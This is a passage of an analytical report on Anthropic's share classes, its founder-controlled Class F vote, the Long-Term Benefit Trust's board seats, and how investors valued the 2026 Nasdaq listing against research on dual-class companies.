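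Investors stood to gain from the change whether or not they had asked for it, since a pause would have cut sales. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Amodei acknowledged in February that Anthropic struggled to balance safety with profits. That commercial pressure could have come from investors, customers or the cost of training models.

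Competition is a better explanation, because Anthropic would have faced it even without outside investors. If one company pauses while the others continue, it may lose its lead without making the world any safer. Anthropic later used similar reasoning in its prospectus, writing that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI, according to Mowshowitz.

The founders also had their own reasons to accept this argument. They had believed since 2021 that Anthropic needed commercial success to lead on safety, so they could have dropped the pause without persuasion from investors. This makes it hard to separate the founders' views from investors' interests. If managers already want to keep up with competitors, investors who want the same thing don't need to pressure them.

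The Pentagon dispute is a less likely cause. The administration considered using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private production, to make Anthropic cooperate. But Hegseth wanted to control how the military used Claude, and removing a rule about when Anthropic must pause would not have given him that control.

Outsiders would need private records to tell these explanations apart. An email in which a fund made its next investment conditional on a weaker policy would be strong evidence of investor pressure. Board minutes that discussed only rivals' progress would suggest that competition was the cause, though directors might leave an investor's phone call out of the minutes. If a manager dropped a proposal for a longer pause because it might upset investors, there might be no record.

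Whoever wanted the change, the limits on investors' votes could not have prevented it, because they do not restrain Anthropic's own leaders.

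## The share classes created for the 2026 stock-market listing

Anthropic's leaders gained new protection from investors in November 2026, when the company listed on Nasdaq under a new charter. The charter divides the stock into five classes, one of which is a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Founder LLC, whose members are seven co-founders, holds that share.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights | Conversion | End date |
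|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and most other stockholders | One per share | Full | None | None |
| N | Mainly strategic investors, and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer | None |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None | Before the listing, only with the consent of the Trust and of large majorities of other classes | None |
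| F | The Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | None | None reported | When the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None | None reported | None reported |

Unequal voting rights are common among technology companies. Of the 31 that went public in the US in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Founders' shares are usually ordinary investments with extra votes, often ten each. Anthropic's Classes T, F and E, by contrast, have no investment value and exist only to assign votes.

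### How the founders got their majority

Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, which reported the plan in August 2026. Their ordinary shares would not have given them control of a listed company, because each of the seven owned roughly 2% of Anthropic and each sale of new stock reduced that percentage.

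By 24 September the company was asking its stockholders to approve the change. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes the plan as similar to the one at Palantir, a data-analysis company whose three founders hold a class of stock with a variable number of votes. Anthropic's founders would have 50.1% of the votes on most matters as long as three of them kept a minimum number of shares. They would not control elections to the whole board. Employees would get a special class of stock to break ties on some issues.

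Stockholders must have approved the plan, because Delaware law requires their consent to a charter amendment of this kind, and Zinner reports from the final prospectus that the new charter includes the Class F share. The vote count does not seem to be public. Delaware also lets stockholders consent in writing, so there may have been no meeting where a result was announced. The count would be useful mainly as evidence of what investors thought. A near-unanimous vote would suggest that they trusted the founders or cared little about voting power, while a narrow one would suggest that many objected.

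Investors also lost their one reserved board seat. The general vote now fills that seat as well as the two that common stockholders used to fill, so the founders can choose all three directors. Investors would probably have lost their reserved seat anyway, because preferred stock normally turns into common stock when a company lists. But without the Class F share, stockholders other than the founders would have had about 80% of the votes for all three seats.

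### How the Class F share works

A share with ten votes loses influence as a company issues more stock. The Class F share does not, because its number of votes rises with the number of Class A votes:

Class F votes = Class A votes × 50.1 ÷ 49.9

If there are 1,000 Class A votes, the Class F share has about 1,004, which is 50.1% of the total. If the company sells another 1,000 Class A shares, the Class F share's votes rise to about 2,008, which is still 50.1%. Anthropic can therefore sell any number of voting shares without reducing the founders' majority. Under the old charter, such sales could have left the founders with too few votes to block an override of the Trust.

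The 50.1% applies to any matter the company puts to its stockholders generally, such as the three board elections, a merger, or a charter amendment the board has proposed. It also applies to proposals from other stockholders. If a pension fund proposed that Anthropic publish more about its safety testing and every other Class A holder agreed, the founders could still defeat it. The prospectus warns Class A holders that they generally cannot affect a result "regardless of how they vote".

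The members of the Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, points out with some alarm that any four of them can control the share, because a majority directs it. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, is not a member and has no say in how the LLC votes. The company told the Next Web that it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder", according to Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*.

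When a majority of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If all seven founders vote yes or no, one side will have a majority, so a deadlock requires an abstention, a choice among three or more options, or a vacancy in the LLC. If the founders split three to three over a merger, with one abstaining, and Class A holders favour it by 60% to 40%, the Class F votes also split 60–40 and the merger passes. Public investors would then have decided the matter together with the founders, who own about a fifth of the Class A stock. This gives founders who want to keep the decision among themselves a reason to compromise.

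A founder can lose their place in the LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to a Reuters story in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). If nobody replaces the departing members, the number needed to direct the share falls:

| Founders in the LLC | Needed for a majority |
|---|---|
| 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 |
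| 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |

With three founders left, two people could direct 50.1% of the general votes. These rules also weaken resignation as a form of protest. If three founders quit because they thought the company had become reckless, they would lose their votes in the LLC, and three of the remaining four could then direct the 50.1%. The dissenters would do better to stay and try to persuade one more colleague.

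The share's special votes end once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The September draft that Reuters saw referred to "co-founders or their successors". If successors count and the founders can choose them, the special votes could continue after all the founders are gone.

KSL reports that if the Class F share ends, the board will divide into three groups of similar size that serve three-year terms. Stockholders would then elect only some of their directors each year. A buyer who acquired most of the Class A stock might need up to three years to replace all three directors outside the Trust's control, and the Trust would still elect the other four.

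### Why Class N shares gain votes when sold

Class N denies votes to particular holders. Google has a conflict of interest because it is both a rival and a supplier to Anthropic. A pension fund that buys Google's Class N shares has no such conflict, so Anthropic has no similar reason to deny it votes. Converting the shares to voting stock when they are sold also helps Anthropic raise money. If they stayed non-voting after a sale, Google could not expect the full market price for them and would have wanted to pay Anthropic less.

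The buyer must be unaffiliated with the seller. Otherwise Google could transfer its shares to a subsidiary and have the subsidiary vote them.

The rule may not cover Class A shares that a strategic investor buys on Nasdaq. Class A stock does not convert into Class N, so the investor would apparently get the votes. Only its contracts with Anthropic, including the ownership caps, could prevent this. It would matter little while the founders hold 50.1% of the votes, since they could outvote an investor that bought all the other voting shares.

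Sales of Class N stock also reduce other public investors' voting power. Each converted share adds a vote to Class A, but Class A as a whole still holds only 49.9% of the general votes, and the founders still hold 50.1%.

### What a founder and a public investor own

After the listing, Anthropic had about 13.4 billion shares outstanding, including the extra shares the banks bought. About 4.8 billion were Class N, held by strategic investors and the Public Benefit Fund. The examples below treat the other 8.6 billion as Class A.

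According to Lichtenberg, each of the seven founders owned about 240 million Class A shares, or 1.68 billion in total. Each founder's shares were 1.8% of the company and worth about $20 billion at the listing price.

The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stock, and Lichtenberg notes that they could give away 98% and still keep their say over the Class F vote. The table assumes that the recipients keep the shares and vote independently, and that the founders all vote together.

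| Shares the founders keep | Economic interest | Voting power without Class F | Voting power with Class F |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them (1.68 billion) | 12.5% | 19.5% | 59.8% |
| 20% (336 million) | 2.5% | 3.9% | 52.0% |
| 2% (34 million) | 0.25% | 0.4% | 50.3% |

In the first row, Class A has 49.9% of all general votes and the Class F share has the other 50.1%. The founders' Class A shares give them 19.5% of that class's votes, or 9.7% of all general votes.

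The final prospectus's widest count is 18.1 billion shares, which includes shares that Anthropic might still have to issue. The founders' current shares make up 9.3% of that total, compared with 12.5% on a narrower count.

An ordinary founders' class with ten votes a share would not have suited Anthropic, as the second row shows. It would have given the founders about 71% of the general votes at the listing. But founders' shares usually drop to one vote each when they change hands, so giving away 80% of their shares would have cut that to about 29%. The Class F share lets the founders give away most of their wealth without giving up control.

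This makes the pledge easier to keep, but it also means the people who control the vote will bear a shrinking share of the losses from their mistakes. If the founders keep 2.5% of the company and make a decision that destroys $100 billion of its value, they lose $2.5 billion and the other shareholders lose $97.5 billion. That could be an advantage for a company that intends to give up profit for safety, because the founders would lose less by choosing caution, but they would also lose less through vanity or poor judgment.

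A public investor who owns 1% of Class A has 86 million shares, worth about $7.1 billion at the listing price.

| | Holder of 1% of Class A |
|---|---|
| Economic interest | 0.64% |
| Share of general votes | 0.5% |
| Share of the votes for the Trust's four directors | 0% |

The investor's share of the general votes is not much smaller than its economic interest, because Amazon, Google and the other Class N holders do not vote. Its 0.5% of the votes has no practical effect when four founders agree. If the founders are deadlocked, the Class F votes follow Class A, so the investor's 1% of Class A counts as 1% of the general votes. If Amazon and Google sold all the shares they held after the listing to unaffiliated buyers, Class A would grow, and the investor's stake would fall to about 0.7% of the class and 0.35% of the general votes.

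### A company that two groups control

Nasdaq treats a company as "controlled" when one holder or group has more than half of the voting power for its directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's four seats. If the Trust lost those seats and the general vote elected the whole board, the founders' 50.1% would probably be enough to keep the company controlled. Public investors therefore could not expect to regain the usual Nasdaq protections even then.

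As Popular AI observes, it would be a mistake to add the founders' 50.1% to the Trust's power as though both were parts of one vote. The two groups elect different directors:

| Matter | Who can decide it | Who else could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Electing four directors | The Trust | Whoever must give an additional approval for one of the four |
| Electing the other three | The founders | Nobody |
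| Amending the charter | The board and the founders together | The Trust or Class N holders, if the change harms their class's rights |
| Selling the whole company | The board and the founders together | Nobody, unless the charter adds a requirement |
| Approving a stockholder's proposal | The founders | Nobody |

The additional approval appears in Zinner's account of the final prospectus. It could matter a lot in a dispute, because whoever gives it could, by refusing, limit the Trust to choosing three directors, one short of a majority.

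The exemption that comes with controlled-company status lets Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, sit on the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. The trustees must notify this committee before they appoint a new trustee, so she can object to a proposed trustee in advance, although the committee has no veto.

### Can founders and employees overrule the Trust?

Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. This would be a much greater power than electing three directors, so the conclusion is worth checking against the ways stockholders can normally change a company's structure.

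The founders' 50.1% would not be enough to remove Class T's special right through an ordinary charter amendment. The board would have to propose the amendment, and the Trust elects most of the board. Delaware law would also give Class T a separate vote, and the Trust holds the only Class T share. A merger can sometimes remove a class's rights without a separate vote, but it would also need the board's approval.

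If Anthropic had applied the old supermajority override's final threshold, 85% of all votes, to the new general vote, the founders and employees probably could not reach it on their own. The founders now have 59.8% of the votes, counting both the Class F share and their Class A stock, so they would need another 25.2 percentage points. Employees could supply those only if they owned about 63% of the Class A stock that the founders do not own. That is 4.3 billion shares, or nearly a third of the company, which seems unlikely after so many rounds of outside investment.

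The founders and employees could overrule the Trust by themselves only if the new rules created a special procedure, such as ending the Trust's powers after separate votes of Class F and Class E. Class E makes such a procedure plausible. It has no economic value, excludes the founders and votes only on limited matters, which Popular AI describes as "specified protections", so the company had little reason to create it unless employees' consent was meant to decide something that the general vote could not. The earlier description of employees' votes as tie-breakers is also consistent with this procedure, since they could decide a dispute between the founders and the Trust.

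Mowshowitz's claim is therefore probably right if it refers to a special vote. The founders' 50.1% would not be enough to remove the Trust, but employees could not remove it without the founders' votes.

Outside investors have less say in either case. Under the old charter's class-by-class override, holders of Series A stock and holders of later voting preferred stock each had to consent before the Trust's powers could be removed, but employees did not. If founders and employees can now remove those powers together, employees have replaced investors as the group whose agreement the founders need. Investors could then no longer block the removal with their votes, and any who wanted to weaken the Trust would have to persuade the founders and employees.

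Employees might be a stronger safeguard than investors were. Many of them joined Anthropic because of its mission, and more than 500 signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement. If the founders wanted to abolish the Trust to release a dangerous model, these employees would have reason to refuse. Their response is harder to predict when the dispute is about a leader they trust. Suppose the Trust's four directors vote to dismiss Amodei as chief executive. The founders could keep him on the board, because they elect the other three directors, but only the board could reinstate him as chief executive. The founders might then ask employees to help overrule the Trust. OpenAI's employees helped bring Sam Altman back in 2023 without a formal vote.

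Employees also own ordinary stock or hope to, and they depend on the company's managers for their jobs. If a delay ordered by the Trust's directors threatened to halve the share price, some employees might vote as investors would. The staff will also change, and people who join a large listed company in 2030 may care less about its original purpose than those who voted with their signatures in 2026.

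The company would still be legally committed to its mission if the Class T stock were lost. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". But those provisions leave directors wide discretion, so it would matter a great deal who elected them.

### Power for a mission or for seven people

Anthropic presents founder control as protection for its mission. In its prospectus, it calls its seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns that it may make decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests, even in the long term. One sacrifice it says it has already made, according to Ya Libnan, is not developing image or video generation, because it wanted to use the computing power for research and safety.

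Several features of the structure support this account. The Class F share pays its holder nothing, and no single founder controls it. The founders have pledged most of their wealth to charity. Above all, they do not elect most of the board. SpaceX's 2026 listing, by comparison, concentrated power in Elon Musk.

Critics can accept all of this and still object that the mission depends on what a few people decide. Wise notes that public stockholders must trust that the founders are suitable, because they cannot replace them. Differences in legal duties strengthen this objection. Trustees must use their powers for the Trust's purpose, and directors must consider the company's public benefit, but Delaware law generally lets stockholders vote in their own interest, with some limits on those who control a company. Unless the Founder LLC's own agreement requires more, four founders could vote for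 a merger for the sake of personal fame.

The pledges do not remove the founders' financial interests either. After giving away 80% of their stock, they would each still have shares worth about $4 billion at the listing price. A higher price would also mean more money for the causes they support. A founder who expects their donations to do a lot of good could have an unselfish reason to favour growth over caution.

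Without founder control, the directors would have been chosen in a general vote, with other Class A holders casting about 80% of the votes. Many of those holders would have been fund managers with duties to their own clients, and they could have elected three directors who wanted faster growth. The founders have at least spent years working on AI safety and made some sacrifices for it. Someone who cares mainly about the mission might reasonably prefer the founders to public shareholders, while still wishing that somebody could remove them.

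Investors lost their power in two stages. As the Trust acquired its seats, the power to elect most of the board passed from investors to trustees with a legal duty to the mission. At the listing, investors lost the other board seats, the general vote and probably their part in overriding the Trust. Those powers went to the seven founders, who share the power to override the Trust with employees. The second reading therefore describes the listing better, even if the founders use everything they gained to protect the mission.

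The first reading could become more accurate as the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects them to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely and the Trust to take over once enough of them have gone. Public investors would then control the general vote for the first time, but that vote elects only three of the seven directors. Sarah Kreps told Ortutay that the real test of Anthropic's commitment will come when the public benefit becomes costly. While the founders hold the Class F share, putting the public benefit first at such a time requires restraint from them as well as from the Trust, because they, not the trustees, manage the company every day.

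## What investors paid for shares with little or no say

Anthropic warned buyers of its Class A stock that their votes would almost never matter, and they still paid more than any earlier investor had. They might have paid even more for shares with ordinary rights, but that is hard to test because Anthropic has never sold such shares to the public.

### From about $5 billion to $965 billion

| Date | Transaction | Valuation of Anthropic | Directors the Trust could elect |
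|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Series A, $124 million | Not announced | None |
| 2022 | Series B, $580 million | At most about $6.4 billion | None |
| Early 2023 | Google's first purchase | Roughly $5 billion | None |
| March 2024 | FTX estate's sale | At least about $11 billion | 1 of 5 |
| March 2025 | Funding round | $61.5 billion | 3 of 5 |
| September 2025 | Series F, $13 billion | $183 billion | 3 of 5 |
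| February 2026 | Series G, $30 billion | $380 billion | 4 of 7 |
| April 2026 | Google's and Amazon's purchases | $350 billion | 4 of 7 |
| May 2026 | Series H, $65 billion | $965 billion | 4 of 7 |

The figures for 2022 and March 2024 are limits worked out from FTX's stake. FTX paid about $500 million for shares that made up 7.84% of the company in early 2024. Later rounds had diluted that stake, so FTX bought at a valuation of no more than $6.4 billion. Its estate then sold 29.5 million shares for $884 million. Those shares made up at most 7.84% of the company, so the buyers valued Anthropic at $11 billion or more.

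SmartAsset lists the valuations from September 2025 onwards. Those for the three funding rounds are "post-money", meaning they include the cash each round raised.

Nearly all of the rise in valuation came after November 2024, when the Trust gained the right to elect most of the board. Investors in May 2026 bought at almost sixteen times the March 2025 valuation and got a smaller say than the Series A investors had in 2021. The May 2026 investors included large, conventional institutions. MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process* names Capital Group and Singapore's GIC among the co-leaders, and Baillie Gifford, Blackstone and T. Rowe Price among the other significant investors.

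### The listing price and the first two weeks

Anthropic planned to sell the public 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to EconoTimes. On 18 November, it announced that it had sold 980 million at $83. The sale raised $81 billion, a third more than the roughly $61 billion the original plan would have raised at the middle of its price range.

At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). This fully diluted figure counts about 18.1 billion shares, including those Anthropic may still have to issue. The 13.4 billion shares that existed after the listing were worth about $1.1 trillion.

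The increase from $965 billion to $1.5 trillion also overstates the May investors' gain, because the later total includes newly issued shares. The price of their shares rose 41%, from $58.90 to $83.

| When | Price | Compared with $83 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| 20 November, close | $88.91 | +7% |
| Low in the following week | $73.85 | −11% |
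| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% |
| Close reported on 3 December | $119.68 | +44% |

The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3% on the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). People who bought Anthropic shares at the opening trade had lost 13% by the close. The next week's low and the rebound on 30 November come from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), and the latest close comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

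### How much did the listing raise?

Reports of the sum range from $81 billion to nearly $120 billion because they include different shares, but all are correct. The table uses the numbers Anthropic gave when the sale closed, and Zinner's figure for what the company kept.

| Sum | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $81.3 billion | The 980 million shares in the public offering |
| $93.5 billion | The same, plus the 147 million extra shares that the banks bought |
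| $107.3 billion | The public offering without the extra shares, plus the private sale of Class N stock |
| $119.5 billion | All of these shares |
| About $117 billion | What Anthropic kept after fees, and after existing stockholders took about $2 billion for shares they sold |

Anthropic raised more than SpaceX had that June, if the extra shares bought by the banks are counted for both companies. Anthropic's total is then $93.5 billion. SpaceX's is more than $85 billion, according to the finance professors Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, calls Anthropic's listing the largest ever, but bases this on the $81 billion figure, which leaves out the extra shares.

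Some of the money, including the $10 billion from Google, replaced earlier promises to invest. The chipmaker AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as it delivered chips, and the $2.5 billion it paid in November counts towards that. The listing therefore added about $105 billion to the money Anthropic could already expect, though Google and AMD had attached conditions to their earlier promises.

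### What is a governance discount?

A *governance discount* is the amount investors take off a share's price because they distrust how the company makes decisions or have no power to change them. Suppose a company's future profits are worth $100 a share if stockholders have ordinary votes. If the shares carry no votes, investors see a one-in-ten chance that the directors will halve the company's value through a mistake that stockholders would have blocked. The expected loss is $5 a share, so investors will pay $95.

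The same reasoning can produce a premium. If investors also expect secure founders to make better long-term decisions, and value that at $8 a share, they will pay $103. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentioned only the discount, suggesting that Anthropic's public benefit status could lead some investors to mark down the stock.

The seller bears the cost of a discount because it raises less money for each share it issues. A buyer who pays $95 for a share that would otherwise sell for $100 has already been compensated for the risk. Anthropic issued about 1.42 billion shares in November. If its governance lowered the price by 5%, each share would otherwise have sold for about $87.40, and the company gave up around $6 billion.

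Nobody can observe the $87.40, so researchers look for a discount by comparing voting and non-voting shares of the same company, or companies that are alike except in their voting rules. They can also watch how a company's share price moves when it changes those rules.

### Did Google pay less for shares without votes?

Anthropic's listing seems to offer an unusually clean comparison of what investors paid for voting and non-voting stock. On the same day, it sold Class A stock to the public and Class N stock to Google and six other companies, both for $83 a share. Class N differs from Class A mainly in having no votes.

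The $83 Google paid does not show that investors think votes are worthless. Google's shares gain votes on resale, so it gives up only the votes it would have cast before selling, and the founders could have outvoted it anyway. The price would be stronger evidence if the shares stayed non-voting forever.

Nor did Google and Anthropic bargain over the price in November. Their agreement from March had already tied it to whatever the public paid.

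Unlike most buyers at the listing, Google also had a right to buy $10 billion of stock at the offer price. If its 120.5 million shares had been Class A, they would have been worth $1.7 billion more at the first day's close than Google paid for them. Such a right could make up for a lack of votes even if non-voting shares cost the same as voting shares. An investor who bought as many shares on the market would have paid more and received votes that could not change a result.

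In May, Amazon bought non-voting stock in the Series H round, presumably at the same $58.90 that other investors paid. This also suggests that the bargain price Amazon and Google got in April reflected the computing power they supplied more than their lack of votes.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, is a better comparison. Its Class A shares have one vote each, while its Class C shares have none and remain non-voting when sold. Both classes trade on Nasdaq, usually at prices within a few percent of each other, and the non-voting shares have sometimes cost slightly more.

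But Alphabet's founders hold a third class with ten votes a share, which gives them a majority, so the small gap shows only the price of a vote that cannot decide anything. Levit, Malenko and Maug (2026), whose model Adams and Ferreira summarise, show that a vote can have a price of zero even when insiders and outside stockholders want different things. If investors mark down all Alphabet shares because the founders control the company, both classes fall together and the gap stays small. Similarly, the equal price of Anthropic's two classes does not show whether investors discounted both.

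### Research on companies with unequal votes

Comparisons between companies can detect a discount that affects every class of a company's shares. They have become easier as *dual-class* companies, which have two or more share classes with different voting rights, have become more common. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counts 37 dual-class companies among the 90 operating companies that listed in the US in 2025, or 41%, compared with an average of 10% from 1980 to 2024.

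Ritter also measured how such companies' shares performed over the three years after listing. He compared each company with an established one of similar market value and similar *book-to-market ratio*, the accounting value of a company's net assets divided by its market value.

| Listings, 1980–2024 | Companies | Average first-day rise | Three-year return against similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|
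| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 33.1% | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 31.0% | −2.4 points |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 12.9% | −12.1 points |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 11.9% | −13.8 points |

The good returns on dual-class technology stocks do not show that buyers paid full price for them. Ritter measures three-year returns from the first day's closing price, so if investors had marked the shares down too far by then, the later recovery would produce good returns. The companies may also have done better than anyone expected, and a few enormous successes can raise the average for all 309 stocks. Outside technology, unequal voting rights made little difference to returns.

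In Adams and Ferreira's survey, the clearest evidence of a discount on dual-class shares comes from Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter (2008), who followed 2,622 US companies that listed between 1990 and 1998. The 253 dual-class companies sold at lower prices relative to earnings than the others, both at listing and in each of the next five years. Their later returns were not unusually low, so buyers had apparently paid a fair price and insiders had borne the cost of the discount. When 37 of these companies gave up their unequal votes, their shares rose 5% to 6% more than expected.

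Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) found that in 503 dual-class companies, an extra dollar of company cash was worth less to outside stockholders the more the insiders' votes exceeded their economic interest. Investors seem to have expected those insiders to waste some of the cash, which is one reason they might want a discount. This could matter to Anthropic, which gained $117 billion in cash from its listing. The finding is a correlation, however, and low insider ownership may explain it better than concentrated votes.

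Newer studies find that the effect depends on a company's age. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024) matched 563 dual-class companies with single-class ones of similar industry, size and profitability that had listed within two years of them. They compared *Tobin's q*, roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. At the end of the listing year, it averaged 3.20 for the dual-class companies and 2.81 for the others, a premium of about 14%. From the seventh year onwards, the dual-class companies traded at a discount.

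The premium existed only in companies where a founder younger than 49 was a manager. The later discount was concentrated in companies whose insiders had sold stock but kept their votes, which widened the gap between their voting power and their economic interest. Kim and Michaely (2019) found a similar pattern among 920 companies, where young companies had a premium of about 9% and the premium disappeared with age.

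Anthropic resembles the young companies in these studies. Its founders run it, and Dario Amodei is in his early forties. On this evidence, investors might have paid a little extra for founder control in 2026, and might start to pay less because of it in the 2030s.

But the gap between the founders' voting power and their economic interest is 47 percentage points, compared with an average of 15 to 23 points in the matched study, and it will grow slightly as they give their stock away. Cremers and colleagues favour rules that end unequal votes after a fixed period of at least seven years, but the Class F share has no expiry date. None of these samples seems to include a company like Anthropic, where a trust with no money at stake elects most of the directors. An investor might trust the founders and still worry about the trustees, or the reverse.

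Adams and Ferreira conclude that the research has not settled whether dual-class shares raise or lower a company's value. Companies choose their own voting rules, so those with unequal votes differ in other ways too.

### What institutions objected to

SOC Investment Group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds, published a letter on 10 November urging caution about the listing. It also asked the two lead banks, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, to postpone the listing. The banks went ahead and priced the shares above the expected range eight days after the letter.

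Firms that rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) risks had concerns too. *Anthropic labeled ‘high risk’ as investors’ concerns rise pre-IPO* (Johnson, 2026) reported on the eve of trading that researchers and investors were "raising red flags" about such risks. Investors had wondered since June how Anthropic would deal with earlier complaints about its governance and transparency.

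*Artificial Intelligence and the Real Test of Trust* (2026), by the rating firm Sustainalytics, compares Anthropic with OpenAI on six dimensions, including accountability and transparency. It focuses particularly on Anthropic's forced withdrawal of Fable 5 in June and the swing in the company's valuation that followed. This is a serious risk for investors, but ordinary voting rights would not have protected them from it.

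Harrison Rolfes, an analyst who covers Anthropic, advised investors in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models. The company's defenders can answer that safety is central to its brand, as Rolfes says, and that weak safeguards could bring lawsuits and tighter regulation. This answer holds if caution is profitable in the end, but Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may not be.

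Anthropic's simplest reply to all its critics is that it disclosed all of this, so anyone who disliked the structure could buy something else. On the first page of its registration statement, Anthropic described its "novel capital and corporate governance structure" and set out who would elect the directors.

That reply is fair to a fund manager who chooses individual stocks, but it is less persuasive for people whose pension fund tracks a market index, because they have not chosen Anthropic and their fund cannot easily leave it out. Dual-class companies made up more than 9% of the value of the US stock market from 2013 to 2022, up from just over 2% in the early 1980s, according to *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2026).

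A better reply in June was the argument, made by Fried and a co-author and reported by Fortune, that Anthropic had a better structure than OpenAI because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the Trust's control. By November investors had probably lost that power, so the argument no longer worked for people buying the stock.

Fried had also thought that OpenAI's structure might make it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. Anthropic's listing is evidence that a company can command a high price even when a mission-minded body controls it. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, according to Stan.

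Many institutions object to unequal voting rights but buy the shares anyway. Lichtenberg notes that big investors have fought such structures for years, but that the companies they most want to own are especially likely to use them. Field and Lowry (2022) found that mutual funds were less likely to support the directors of newly listed dual-class companies, particularly where insiders' votes far exceeded their stakes. A fund can also withhold support from directors at Anthropic, but the founders can outvote it.

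### Why a high price cannot show that investors valued the governance

Three investors could each have paid $83 a share for different reasons. One thinks Anthropic's growth justifies $100 and takes off 17% because of the governance. Another thinks growth justifies $83 and does not care who votes. A third thinks it justifies $75 and adds $8 because the founders and the Trust will keep the company from doing something disastrous. We cannot tell from the price which kind of investor was buying.

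Expectations of growth had changed greatly by the time of the listing. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025. Between May and November, the share price rose 41% even though investors lost their reserved board seat and probably their part in overriding the Trust. Losing these rights may not have affected the price, or the shares might have risen more, perhaps 50%, if investors had kept them.

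A discount of 5% or 10% would also be small compared with the stock's ordinary movements. The stock rose 15.9% on 30 November. It gained 62% between its late-November low and the close reported on 3 December, with no change in voting rights. The gap between the offer price and the first day's close cost Anthropic about $20 billion on the shares it issued, more than three times what a 5% governance discount would have cost.

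Scarcity also pushed the price up. The public offering, including the banks' extra shares, covered about 8% of the shares outstanding, and lock-up agreements kept many existing holders from selling. With so few shares on sale, a fund that would pay only $60 because it dislikes the Class F share has no effect on the price if others will buy everything at $83. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic also set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors, whose orders would have added to the competition for the remaining shares. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, Stan reports.

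Before the listing, some buyers accepted far worse terms than a lack of votes when they bought stakes in pooled vehicles that claimed to hold Anthropic stock. RealClearMarkets' *With Anthropic, Do Investors Own What They Think They Own?* (2026) argues that some of these stakes were bets on Anthropic's valuation and gave no right to any shares. Buyers who didn't check whether they were getting a real stake probably gave little thought to who elects the directors.

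Index funds add demand that doesn't depend on governance. If Anthropic makes up 2% of an index, a fund that tracks the index puts about 2% of its money into the stock, whatever its managers think of the Trust. Axios pointed out in June that investors would already have seen from SpaceX's listing how new rules for adding companies to indexes worked. Traders who expect index funds to buy may buy first, which raises the price before the funds buy.

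High demand may explain both the price and the lack of votes. Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) found that founders were more likely to keep control when private capital was plentiful. A founder with many willing investors can refuse to give any of them power and still get a high price. Weak voting rights and a high valuation would then occur together, though neither had caused the other.

*Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026) suggests that insider sales and the end of the lock-ups, which will make more shares available, could decide whether the price stays above $100. If the price falls then, governance will be only one of several possible reasons. The best evidence of governance's effect on the price would come from a change in the voting rules while the shares are trading, like the unifications that raised prices by 5% to 6% in the 1990s. The Class F share could provide such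 a test if it ever ends, but it ends only when most of the founders have gone, and their departure would probably move the price by itself.
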